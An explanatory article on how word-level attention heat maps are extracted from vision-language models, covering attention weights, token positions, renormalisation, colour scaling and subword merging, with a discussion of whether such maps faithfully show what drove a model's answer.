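# Word-level attention maps in multimodal models: how they are made and whether they show where a model looks

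## What is an attention map of a multimodal model supposed to show?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in response. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn and the question "What animal is this?", it might answer "A dog". People who want to know how the model arrived at a word often draw an attention map, which is a heat map laid over the photograph. The map is bright where the model gave parts of the image a high weight while processing that word. A word-level map is a single map for a whole word.

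The weights are numbers from inside the model, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read them. Researchers dispute whether the weights also show which part of the photograph produced the answer. Following the dispute requires some knowledge of what a VLM does with an image and where the weights come from.

### From photograph to answer

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, has a simple version of all three parts. Much of the research on attention maps still uses it, though it is old by now. LLaVA-1.5 joins an existing image encoder (CLIP) to an existing language model (Vicuna) through a small two-layer network called the projector (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with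 Visual Instruction Tuning*).

LLaVA-1.5 works on images of 336 × 336 pixels. Its encoder divides each image into a grid of 24 × 24 square patches, 576 in all (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), so each patch is 14 pixels wide. The encoder turns every patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through layers in which they exchange information. By the end, Vo explains, each vector reflects both local detail and the structure of the whole image. A bright square on an attention map therefore marks a position in the grid whose vector holds more than the pixels underneath it. For example, the vector for a patch of lawn may carry information about the dog standing next to it.

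The projector then converts each patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix. The converted vectors are called image tokens, and the language model handles them much as it handles words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embeddings of any other tokens.

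Many newer models merge neighbouring patches first to save computation, which limits how fine a map can be. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches down to 256 image tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that compresses each block of 2 × 2 patch features into one token, and *VTCBench* (2025) lists the resulting token counts for Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

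| Model | Image size in pixels | Patches | Image tokens | Area under one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 576 | 14 × 14 pixels |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 4,096 | 256 | 56 × 56 pixels |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 896 × 896 (example) | 4,096 | 1,024 | 28 × 28 pixels |
| Qwen3-VL | 896 × 896 (example) | 3,136 | 784 | 32 × 32 pixels |

Qwen3-VL adds a further complication because visual information enters its language model at several depths. Extra features from three levels of the image encoder are added to the image tokens inside the language model's first three layers.

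The question must also be split up, because language models work on subword tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. A common way to choose the fragments is byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from data compression. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, so frequent words end up as one unit while rare words stay in pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model has a separate set of attention weights for each piece, so someone has to merge them to make a single map for the word.

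Image tokens and text tokens now form one sequence. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical layout, in which the system instructions come first, then the image tokens, then the user's question and any text after it. The language model runs this sequence through a stack of decoder layers and uses the final layer's output at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. A three-token answer takes three rounds, and each round can draw on the image again.

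### Where the weights come from

Attention is the step at which one position in the sequence takes in information from others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the version that nearly all these models build on. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the position doing the reading with the key of every position it may read from. A close match gives a high score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the result of the step is the average of the values under those weights. For the whole sequence at once:

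Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that softmax becomes hard to train. For a single query position i, the weight on position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √dₖ)

where the sum runs over every position m that i may read from. The output at i is then the sum of αᵢⱼvⱼ over those positions. If only three positions were available and their scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map displays the α values alone. The values vⱼ, which hold the content that the weights mix together, do not appear in it.

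Each layer runs several copies of this calculation in parallel, each with its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values, and combines their outputs. These copies are called attention heads. The layers are stacked, so the next layer repeats the process on the vectors the previous one produced. The decoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers with eight heads each, which gives 48 sets of self-attention weights for every position. The 4B version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers. Between the attention steps, each layer also passes every position through a feed-forward network, which uses no attention weights.

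In some recent models, only some layers have attention weights of the kind defined above, so there are fewer layers to choose from when making a map. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), three out of every four layers in Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which needs less computation and never computes a softmax weight for each pair of positions. That leaves six usable layers out of 24 in the 2B version.

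The decoder generates text from left to right, so each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the layout that Kang and colleagues describe, the image comes before the question, so the image tokens can't read from the question. Their vectors are the same whether the user asks about the dog or the weather. The model can therefore select what matters for the question only when the text positions read from the image, which is a fair reason to study the weights those positions give to the image tokens.

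To draw a map, one chooses a query position, a layer and a head (or an average over heads), takes the weights on the image tokens and lays them out on the image grid. Kang and colleagues show such maps for LLaVA-1.5, where the token "bird" gives high weight to the patches that contain the bird. The maps also have bright spots at a few unrelated patches, which stay the same whatever the word is and which Kang and colleagues call visual sink tokens. *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) shows a similar map for the generated token "cat" and reports similar bright spots in the background.

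### Where the practice comes from

Maps of this kind are older than today's VLMs. Researchers in image captioning, where a model writes a one-sentence description of a picture, had long illustrated their results with one heat map per word. Vaswani and colleagues said that a side benefit of their design, the transformer, was that it "could yield more interpretable models", and they printed attention patterns for sentences. In *CPTR*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed the attention weights in the last decoder layer of a captioning transformer, from each word of "A teddy bear sitting in a blue chair with a laptop" to the patches of the photograph. They concluded from this one example, judged by eye, that the model attends to the appropriate patches for every word.

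A map from CPTR also has to be read differently from one made with a LLaVA-style model. CPTR's decoder has a separate attention step that reads only from image patches, so the weights over the image always sum to 1. In a LLaVA-style decoder, the image tokens share that total with the system instructions, the question and the answer so far, and the map shows only the image's share. Visualisation tools for vision-language models followed. Kang and colleagues cite Aflalo and colleagues (2022) and Stan and colleagues (2024) for the observation that researchers typically represent a model's focus on an image as such a map.

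### Three meanings of "the model looks at the dog"

Suppose the map for the word "dog" is bright over the dog in the image. The natural caption is "the model looks at the dog", which can mean three different things.

Saying that a model "looks at" a dog may mean only that its attention calculation gave weight to the dog's patches. The map shows whether it did, at least for the layer, head and token used to make the map.

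Readers often take an attention map to mean that the answer depended on the highlighted patches, so that changing them would have changed the answer. The map cannot establish this by itself, because it records only one run of the model, with those patches unchanged. To test the claim, someone has to intervene, for instance by hiding those patches and asking the question again.

The caption may also suggest that the dog's patches are the right evidence, where a sensible person would look to answer the question. A reader could judge this from the photograph and the question, without examining the model.

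Model failures show why these claims should be kept separate. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 on a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. In roughly 15% of them, attention was tightly concentrated on the relevant object, which the paper counts as perfect attention. In its example, the model attends solely to a chair and answers "No" to "Is there a chair?". The attention weight went to the right evidence, but the map doesn't show whether the "No" depended on the chair's patches. The paper's explanation, that attention retrieved the right feature and the late layers then mistranslated it, is a reasonable guess that the map can't confirm.

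The paper also finds the opposite pattern, with attention scattered across the image in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene such as "Is this a rainy day?". Rain is visible all over a picture, so a diffuse map is about what one should expect, but a viewer looking for one bright spot would distrust it. Across question types, the paper finds almost no correlation between how concentrated the attention is and whether the answer is right. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports the same chair example with the same percentages, so the two papers count as one finding. The 15% is about fifteen cases.

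### Faithfulness and plausibility

Readers of attention maps tend to confuse two properties, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. An attention map is faithful to the extent that its bright regions match what actually produced the answer. It is plausible if it looks right to a person, for example because it covers the object that the answer names. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

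A map can look right without being faithful, or the reverse, as an invented example shows. Suppose the dog in the photograph wears a red lead, and the model answers "A dog". When the dog's whole body is hidden and the lead is left visible, the model still answers "A dog". When only the lead is hidden, it answers "A sheep", so the original answer evidently depended on the lead. Suppose also that the weights in one layer fall on the dog's body and those in another fall on the lead. The first layer's map looks right to almost everyone but is unfaithful, while the second layer's map looks like a mistake but is faithful. Both maps accurately record where the weight went in their layer.

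Finding a map sensible is therefore no test of whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in such a test, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They extend the point to labels made by humans. A hand-drawn outline of the dog records where a person thinks the model should look, so a high overlap between the map and the outline is also evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Scoring maps by overlap would also mark down a faithful map of a wrong answer, and wrong answers are often the ones that most need explaining. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness can do harm. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

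Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and then trying to disprove it. One such check erases the parts that the map ranks highest and looks at whether the decision changes. This check still assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they state but don't endorse. It could fail for the dog photograph. If the lead and the dog's face were each enough for the answer "A dog", hiding only one of them would not change the answer, and a map with one number per square cannot show that either would be enough.

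Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is a mistake to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which the explanation and the model diverge. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input. There is still no agreed way to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the existing tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

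## How is a map read out of the final decoder layer?

The final decoder layer is a popular place to read a map because its output goes straight into the prediction of the next token. Other layers can give very different maps, but the steps are the same:

1. Run the model on the image and the question with software that returns the attention weights.
2. Take the weights of the last layer.
3. Choose the query position that belongs to the word.
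4. Average the weights from that position over the heads.
5. Keep the weights on the image tokens and drop the rest.
6. Divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
7. Arrange them in the rows and columns of the image grid.
8. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, colour it and lay it on top.

Let i be the query position, H the number of heads and αᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ the weight that head h gives from i to image token j. Steps 4 to 6 are then

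mⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ αᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

s = Σⱼ mⱼ

pⱼ = mⱼ / s

where j runs over the image tokens only. The values pⱼ make up the map, and s is the share of the attention weight that fell on the image. Most of the steps allow more than one choice, and some choices change the picture a great deal.

### Getting the weights out of the model

When a developer offers a model only through an API, outside users receive its answers but not its attention weights, so they cannot draw this kind of map.

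Even with an open model, the attention weights aren't available by default. Current software usually computes attention with fused kernels, which do the whole calculation in one go on the graphics chip and never store the full table of weights. Storing it would take a lot of memory. If a prompt for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 takes up 600 positions, 576 of them image tokens, one head has 600 × 600 = 360,000 weights. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, the total is about 369 million weights, or roughly 740 megabytes at two bytes each.

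To see the weights, one loads the model with a slower implementation that stores them, called "eager" attention in Transformers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face. Naqvi (2025), in *Visualising VLM attention*, works through the whole procedure this way in a public notebook, using RoboBrain 2.0, a model with the Qwen2.5-VL design.

The switch should leave the model's answers unchanged apart from rounding, but it may not always. On Hugging Face's user forum, a reply in the thread *Very low hallucination rate & weak attention correlation in "Attention Gap" experiment* cites a bug report in which LLaVA-1.5 produced wrong tokens for some images under eager attention. Running the same prompt both ways and comparing the answers takes little effort. If they differ, the map was made for an answer that the model doesn't normally give.

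### The shape of the weights

In the first pass, the model processes the whole prompt at once. For the 600-position prompt, one layer's attention weights form a tensor (a table with several dimensions) of shape [1, 32, 600, 600], for one prompt, 32 heads, 600 query positions and 600 positions to read from. Row i of a head holds the weights that position i gives to every position, and the causal mask sets every entry to the right of the diagonal to zero.

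The model keeps the keys and values from this pass in memory, so each later step needs only the query of one new token. The tensor then has a single row per head, with shape [1, 32, 1, 601] in the second pass and [1, 32, 1, 602] in the third. Naqvi's run has the same pattern, with [1, 16, 410, 410] followed by [1, 16, 1, 411].

People who expect a square matrix are often puzzled by the single row. In another forum thread, *How to get normal LLava-1.6 attention maps?*, a user gets the shape [1, 32, 1, 2353] and asks how to obtain a "normal" two-dimensional map. This shape is correct, because a generation step computes only one row and a map needs only that row. The only reply is a chatbot's answer, posted by someone who wasn't sure it was right, and it contains two errors.

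When Transformers generates text, it returns a list with one entry per generated token, and each entry contains the layers. The chatbot's code mistakes the last entry, which belongs to the last token, for the last layer. In a single pass without generation, the last entry is the last layer, which may explain the confusion. The code then tries to reshape the whole row into a square image, but the row includes text positions as well as image tokens, and its length, 2,353, is not a square number.

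The layers are also easy to miscount. In the thread *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, a user's script compares layers 0 and 27 as the "start" and "end" of the 7B model, but that model's final layer is 31, counting from zero.

### Which position belongs to which word

A decoder predicts each token from the position before it. Suppose the model answers the 600-position prompt with "A dog". It predicts "A" from the output at position 600, the last one in the prompt. "A" then becomes position 601, and the model predicts "dog" from the output there. The token "dog" becomes position 602, from which the model predicts the next token, perhaps a full stop.

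This leaves two candidates for the map of "dog". The weights at position 601 helped produce the word, so they are the ones that can help explain why the model wrote it. The model computes the weights at position 602, the word's own position, only after writing "dog", so they can't have contributed to it.

Miech, Alayrac and colleagues make this correction explicitly in *Thinking Fast and Slow* (2021). Their model searches for images by computing how likely a caption is for each image, and like CPTR it has a separate attention step that reads only from the image. In their figures, they shift the input tokens back by one word so that each map appears beside the word the model is predicting. In one example, the map for "peach" falls on a woman's peach-coloured shirt. Without the shift, that map would appear beside the word before "peach".

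Miech and colleagues use captions that people had already written, and the same approach works for an answer a VLM has already generated. The prompt and answer go through the model in a single pass, and row i − 1 is read for the token at position i. The causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier rows, so the weights match those from step-by-step generation apart from rounding.

When the Transformers library generates the text, each entry in its list belongs to the token produced by that pass, and the last row of the entry is the right one to read. Mistakes are more likely in hand-written loops. The user in the "Attention Gap" thread wanted to compare the attention behind real objects with the attention behind objects that LLaVA-1.5 had made up. The user's script feeds a token into the model and files the weights from that pass under that token, but those weights belong to the prediction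 of the next token. The person who replied found several other bugs but did not mention this one.

For a word in the question, there is no prediction to explain because the user supplied the word, so the natural position to read is the word's own. In the final layer, however, that map shows a calculation that doesn't affect the answer. The final layer's output at each position is used only to predict the next token, and the model discards these predictions at every prompt position except the last. In earlier layers, the weights at a question word can affect the answer because later positions use the result.

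### An example with four patches and two heads

Suppose an image has four image tokens in a 2 × 2 grid, and the layer has two heads. The sequence also contains a start token and some text.

| | Start token | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
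| Average | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Image only, renormalised | | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.125 | |

Only 20% of all attention weight fell on the image, and about 10% fell on the top-right patch alone. Another 60% went to the start token, which the map leaves out. The finished map looks focused because more than half of its total is in the top right.

Renormalising helps when comparing the patterns of two maps, but it removes the information about how much of each word's attention went to the image. The map would look identical if the image had received 2% of the weight in the same proportions. A map should therefore come with its value of s.

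The map also depends on which heads are used. Head 1 alone would put 0.80 of the map in the top right, and head 2 alone would give a flat map, so the average matches neither. Miech and colleagues show a single head for each word and layer, the one with the highest average score over the image before the softmax. In the "Visual Fading" thread, the user averages over heads, and a reply recommends also taking the maximum over heads, in case most of the information from the image comes through a few of them.

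Some people renormalise each head before averaging, which gives every head equal weight in the map, however little of its attention is on the image. This makes no difference in the table, because both heads put 20% of their attention on the image. If head 2 had instead put 0.10 on each patch, or 40% in total, averaging first would put 0.43 of the map in the top right, while renormalising first would still put 0.525 there.

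### How much of the weight falls on the image?

Published values of s vary widely. The user in the "Attention Gap" thread found 8–9% for object words in LLaVA-1.5, averaged over heads and over layers 10 to 25. Naqvi's values range from 10% to 33% across the 27 tokens of one answer, averaged over all layers. zjysteven (2024) describes a tool for LLaVA-1.5 in *Visualizing the attention of vision-language models* and reports about 45% for the word "apple", which the model was copying from a picture of program code.

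These numbers come from different models, tasks and layers, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. They may also differ because people treat the start token differently. This token often gets a large weight whatever the text is, and many people set that weight to zero. Naqvi does so and then rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the four-patch example, this would raise the image's share from 20% to 50% without any change in what the model did. The map would stay the same, since the proportions between the patches don't change.

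This is no longer true for an average over several layers. Rescaling each layer after removing the start token enlarges the remaining weights most in the layers where the start token received the most attention, so those layers count for more in the final map.

Naqvi also deletes the system instructions from the prompt because they seemed to attract a lot of attention and skew the map. This is a more serious change than setting a weight to zero afterwards, which alters only the map, because it changes the model's input and may therefore change its answer.

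### Putting the weights back on the image

This step is easy in LLaVA-1.5 because its 576 image tokens are consecutive in the sequence, ordered row by row from the top left. One finds the first image token and reshapes the 576 weights starting there into a 24 × 24 grid. Counting the image tokens first is a sensible precaution, and the script in the "Attention Gap" thread skips any image that doesn't have 576.

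Models with dynamic resolution, which preserve an image's proportions, require a different grid for each image. Naqvi's photograph of two cats measured 644 × 476 pixels after processing. The model divides it into 46 × 34 patches and merges these in 2 × 2 blocks into 23 × 17 = 391 image tokens. Naqvi gives the product as 392. The slice of weights in the notebook contains 392 values, but one of them belongs to the marker before the image.

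The notebook also swaps the dimensions of the patch grid, arranging the tokens in 46 rows of 34 instead of 34 rows of 46. Because the tokens come in reading order, breaking the rows at the wrong length shifts each row relative to the one above it, and an upright object appears as a diagonal streak. The software raises no error because both grids have the same number of cells. Testing the code on an image with one obvious object in a corner would catch the mistake.

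Tiling is harder to deal with. LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family, encodes the whole image once and then again as a set of crops. With four crops and 729 tokens per view, the sequence holds 3,645 image tokens from five overlapping views. If the total is too large, the model also shrinks the token grids by interpolation. One could draw a separate map for each view, or place the crop maps side by side and add them to the map of the whole image, but adding them requires deciding how much each view should count.

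In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) keep only the tokens of the whole image, not those of the crops. This gives a clean 27 × 27 grid, but the map omits any detail the model got from a crop.

Some models also pad an image with blank strips to make it square. The grid then covers the padding too, so laying the grid over the unpadded photograph would put the weights in the wrong places. Merlo and colleagues exclude the padding when they add up the attention on the background.

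### Passing the weights back through the image encoder

Merlo and colleagues studied how LLaVA-OneVision names objects that don't belong in a scene, such as a large piece of ham in an office. They tried to account for what an image token has picked up from other parts of the picture. Their procedure differs from the eight steps above in several ways.

They average the decoder's weights over heads, set the weight on the start token to zero and rescale each row to sum to 1. They then average over all decoder layers, so their map is not a map of the final layer. For each generated token they keep the last row, take the weights on the image tokens and renormalise them. Next they use the attention weights inside the image encoder. For each image token j, they take a 27 × 27 map Vⱼ from one encoder layer, and they add these maps together in proportion to the decoder's weights:

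map for output token i = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Vⱼ

Finally, they average over all output tokens except the end-of-answer marker and enlarge the result to the image's size.

The encoder step can blur a map considerably. In the four-patch example, suppose each image token gives 0.4 of its attention to its own patch and 0.2 to each of the other three. The map of 0.175, 0.525, 0.175 and 0.125 becomes 0.235, 0.305, 0.235 and 0.225, which is almost flat. The flatter map could be a fairer picture of where the information came from, but it could also be too flat, because each encoder layer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector, which the attention weights don't include.

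Merlo and colleagues noticed that the encoder attended to the same patches in many images, so they subtract the average encoder map over the whole dataset and set negative values to zero. The result shows where attention was higher than usual. A patch that always gets a lot of attention tends to disappear, even from the map of an image in which it matters.

The paper describes Vⱼ as a column of the encoder's table of weights, in which each row sums to 1. This is odd because column j lists how much every patch took from patch j, while row j would show where token j got its information.

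Merlo and colleagues report that attention to the named object is highest in layers 7 to 15 of the image encoder, and that it is higher when the model names the object correctly. Because the decoder's layers are averaged together before the encoder step, this result doesn't show which decoder layer to read.

### Enlarging and colouring the map

The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. Merlo and colleagues use nearest-neighbour enlargement, which leaves each cell as a visible square. Miech and colleagues use bicubic resizing, which blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs and makes the map look more precise than it is. They compare a model with a 7 × 7 grid to one with a 56 × 56 grid, both on images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a cell is 32 pixels wide in the first and 4 pixels wide in the second. Any curved outline finer than 32 pixels in the 7 × 7 map comes from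 the resizing.

The colour scale can change the impression even more. The table below shows the brightness of each patch in the four-patch example under four common scales, where 0 is the darkest colour and 1 the brightest.

| Scale | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the largest value | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Divided by the largest value, then raised to the power 1/1.5 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
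| Min-max scaling | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Log scale from 0.0001 to 1, before renormalising | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so every map gets one completely dark patch and one completely bright one. The bottom-right patch goes dark even though it received about a quarter as much weight as the brightest. The scaling can also turn tiny differences into a strong pattern. Weights of 0.252, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.248 would become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Naqvi's final maps use the power of 1/1.5, which brightens the weaker regions.

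A log scale has the opposite effect to min-max scaling and makes the four patches look nearly alike. It helps when some weights are hundreds of times larger than others, but its lower limit has to be chosen carefully. The user in the "Visual Fading" thread suspected that LLaVA-1.5 stops reading from the image in its deeper layers. On a log scale from 0.0001 to 1, the image region in layer 27 was an almost uniform dark purple, which the user took as support.

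However, if the weight on the image is spread evenly over 576 tokens, the image could receive up to 5.8% of the total without any token exceeding 0.0001, and the whole region would still have the darkest colour. A reply in the thread suggests summing the image's weights in each layer, which avoids the problem because the sum doesn't depend on a colour scale.

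## How are the pieces of a word merged into one map?

The steps so far produce one map per token, so a word split into several tokens has several maps. People usually average these into one map for the word. The result depends on whether they rescale the maps first. Averaging also relies on the assumption that all the word's tokens are equally relevant to the image.

### Matching tokens to words

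Most tokenizers indicate where words begin. In LLaVA-1.5's tokenizer, only tokens that start a word carry a marker for the space before it. BERT, an older text-only model used in much of the research on attention, instead marks tokens that continue a word, so "artist" can become "art" and "##ist". In both cases, a script can go through the tokens in order and start a new group at each new word.

A script that groups tokens only by spaces can attach punctuation to a word. In "A dog.", it will treat the full stop as a piece of "dog" and average its map into the word's map. Grouping the tokens the model generated is safer than turning the answer into text and tokenizing it again, because the second tokenization can split the words differently. Languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, need a separate tool to decide where words end.

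If the answer is "A Dalmatian", the tokenizer might cut "Dalmatian" into "Dal", "mat" and "ian" (an invented split). Each piece's map comes from the position before it, so the maps for these three pieces are in the rows at "A", "Dal" and "mat".

### The averaging rule

Let n be the number of pieces and mₖⱼ the weight on image token j for piece k, already averaged over heads. The word's weight on image token j is

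Mⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ mₖⱼ

and the result is then renormalised in the same way as a single token's map.

The average is half of an older rule for text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, wanted to know which words BERT's attention heads link together, but the tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data. To get weights between whole words, they averaged the attention from the pieces of a split word and summed the attention to them. For a word W reading from a word U, the rule is

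A(W, U) = (1/|W|) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ

where i runs over the pieces of W, j runs over the pieces of U, and |W| is the number of pieces in W.

Clark and colleagues point out that under this rule the weights from each word still sum to 1. Every token belongs to exactly one word, so summing A(W, U) over all words U counts each position j once. The weights from each piece i of W sum to 1 over all positions, so the total over all pieces is |W|, and dividing by |W| gives 1.

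Other combinations break this property. Suppose a word gives 0.5 of its attention to "the", 0.3 to "art" and 0.2 to "ist". Summing the last two gives "artist" 0.5 and keeps the total at 1. Averaging them would give "artist" 0.25 and a total of 0.75, so "artist" would lose half the attention it receives only because the tokenizer split it. For the attention that "artist" gives to other words and itself, summing the values from "art" and "ist" would produce a total of 2.

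In a VLM, the image's share of a word's attention is the average of the image's shares for the word's pieces. An attention map needs only the averaging part of the rule, because each image token keeps its own square. The summing part is useful for measuring a word's total attention to a group of tokens, such as all the patches that contain the dog.

### Why the order of operations matters

Suppose the pieces of "Dalmatian" have the following weights on an image with four patches.

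| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dal" | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| "mat" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "ian" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average, then renormalise | 0.115 | 0.654 | 0.154 | 0.077 | |
| Renormalise each piece, then average | 0.117 | 0.350 | 0.433 | 0.100 | |

Averaging first puts the peak in the top right, while renormalising each piece first puts it in the bottom left. A viewer would therefore reach a different conclusion about where the model looked for "Dalmatian" depending on the method, although both maps come from the same twelve numbers.

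As with averaging over heads, the order determines how much each piece counts. If sₖ is the image's share for piece k and pₖⱼ is that piece's renormalised map, averaging first gives

Pⱼ = Σₖ (sₖ / Σₗ sₗ) pₖⱼ

so each piece counts in proportion to the attention it gave to the image. Here "Dal" makes up 77% of the map, "mat" 15% and "ian" 8%. Renormalising first gives each piece a third. The single bright patch of "ian" then dominates, even though it represents only 2% of that piece's attention.

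Averaging first is the better default because it stays closer to the weights the model used. The order should still be stated when a map is published. For example, *BERTering RAMS* (2020), a study of how BERT links events to their participants, adopts the rule of Clark and colleagues and specifies that the merging happens before the probability calculations.

Subtraction doesn't have this problem. In *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, Cao, Gui and Wang (2024) average each token's attention over all layers and heads, then subtract the mean map of all the tokens in the answer. This removes bright spots that appear whatever the token is. They apply this step, which they call normalisation, before averaging the maps of a phrase. Averaging first would give the same result, because they subtract the same map from every token's map.

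The subtraction fails on very short answers. If the answer consists only of the word being mapped, the word's average and the answer's average are the same, so the difference is zero everywhere.

### Do all pieces depend on the image equally?

A plain average treats the pieces as equally informative about the image. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, give a reason to doubt this. They asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and its answer was "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." They then compared the probability of each token in that answer given the original image with its probability given a fully blurred one.

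The tokens "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" stayed almost as probable when the image was blurred. Once "Leon" is in the text, the model can finish the name without seeing the painting. The image still mattered to the name as a whole, because the model named Vincent van Gogh when it answered freely from the blurred image. This is a single illustrated answer, and there is no count of how often the pattern occurs. Two of the four tokens, "da" and "V", begin new words, so the example is as much about a long name as about a split word.

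Xing and colleagues measure a token's dependence on the image with a log-likelihood ratio:

LLRₜ = log P(aₜ | image, question, earlier tokens) − log P(aₜ | blurred image, question, earlier tokens)

A log ratio near zero means that the token was about as likely without the visual detail. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens' log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole answer. Invented probabilities for "Dalmatian" show how uneven the tokens' contributions can be.

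| Piece | Probability with the photograph | Probability with the blurred image | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dal" | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| "mat" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "ian" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Whole word | 0.564 | 0.026 | 3.06 |

About 98% of the word's dependence on the image comes from "Dal". If a map weighted the three pieces equally, two thirds of it would come from steps at which the model's output barely depended on the image.

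Xing and colleagues explain only the tokens with a ratio above a threshold, and they leave out the first token of the answer. That token often becomes much less likely under the blur because it determines how the sentence will go, as "Yes" does in the answer about Leonardo. Leaving it out suits full sentences, but if the whole answer were "Dalmatian", the method would discard "Dal", the only piece that depends on the image.

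Xing and colleagues use the selected tokens to make heat maps by hiding and revealing parts of the image, so they never average attention maps. Using LLaVA-1.5 and three sets of questions about images, they compared their selection with using every token in the answer and with using whole keywords picked out by a tagging tool. The deletion score measures how much of the model's confidence remains as the areas brightest on the map are removed from the image, so lower is better. The insertion score measures how much confidence returns as those areas are added to a blurred image, so higher is better.

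| Tokens used | MMVP deletion / insertion | MMStar deletion / insertion | CV-Bench deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by ratio | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| All tokens | 0.403 / 0.784 | 0.286 / 0.906 | 0.409 / 0.967 |
| Whole keywords | 0.367 / 0.809 | 0.302 / 0.931 | 0.402 / 0.899 |

Selecting by ratio beats using all tokens on four of the six scores, mostly by small margins. It beats using whole keywords on five scores and ties on the sixth, but on MMVP the difference is only 0.001 or 0.002. The keyword tool may also have picked different words, so these results can't isolate the effect of dropping the later pieces of a word.

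An experiment in the supplement to *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* seems to suggest that later pieces of a word can also depend on the image. The main experiments block chosen attention connections in LLaVA-1.5-13b and measure how far the probability of the answer's first subword token falls. Repeating them for the final subword token, on six types of question, gave similar results. If later pieces never needed the image, blocking the connections from the question to the image should have had little effect on them. But the answers are usually one word or phrase, and when an answer is a single token, its first and final tokens are the same, so the two results agree automatically.

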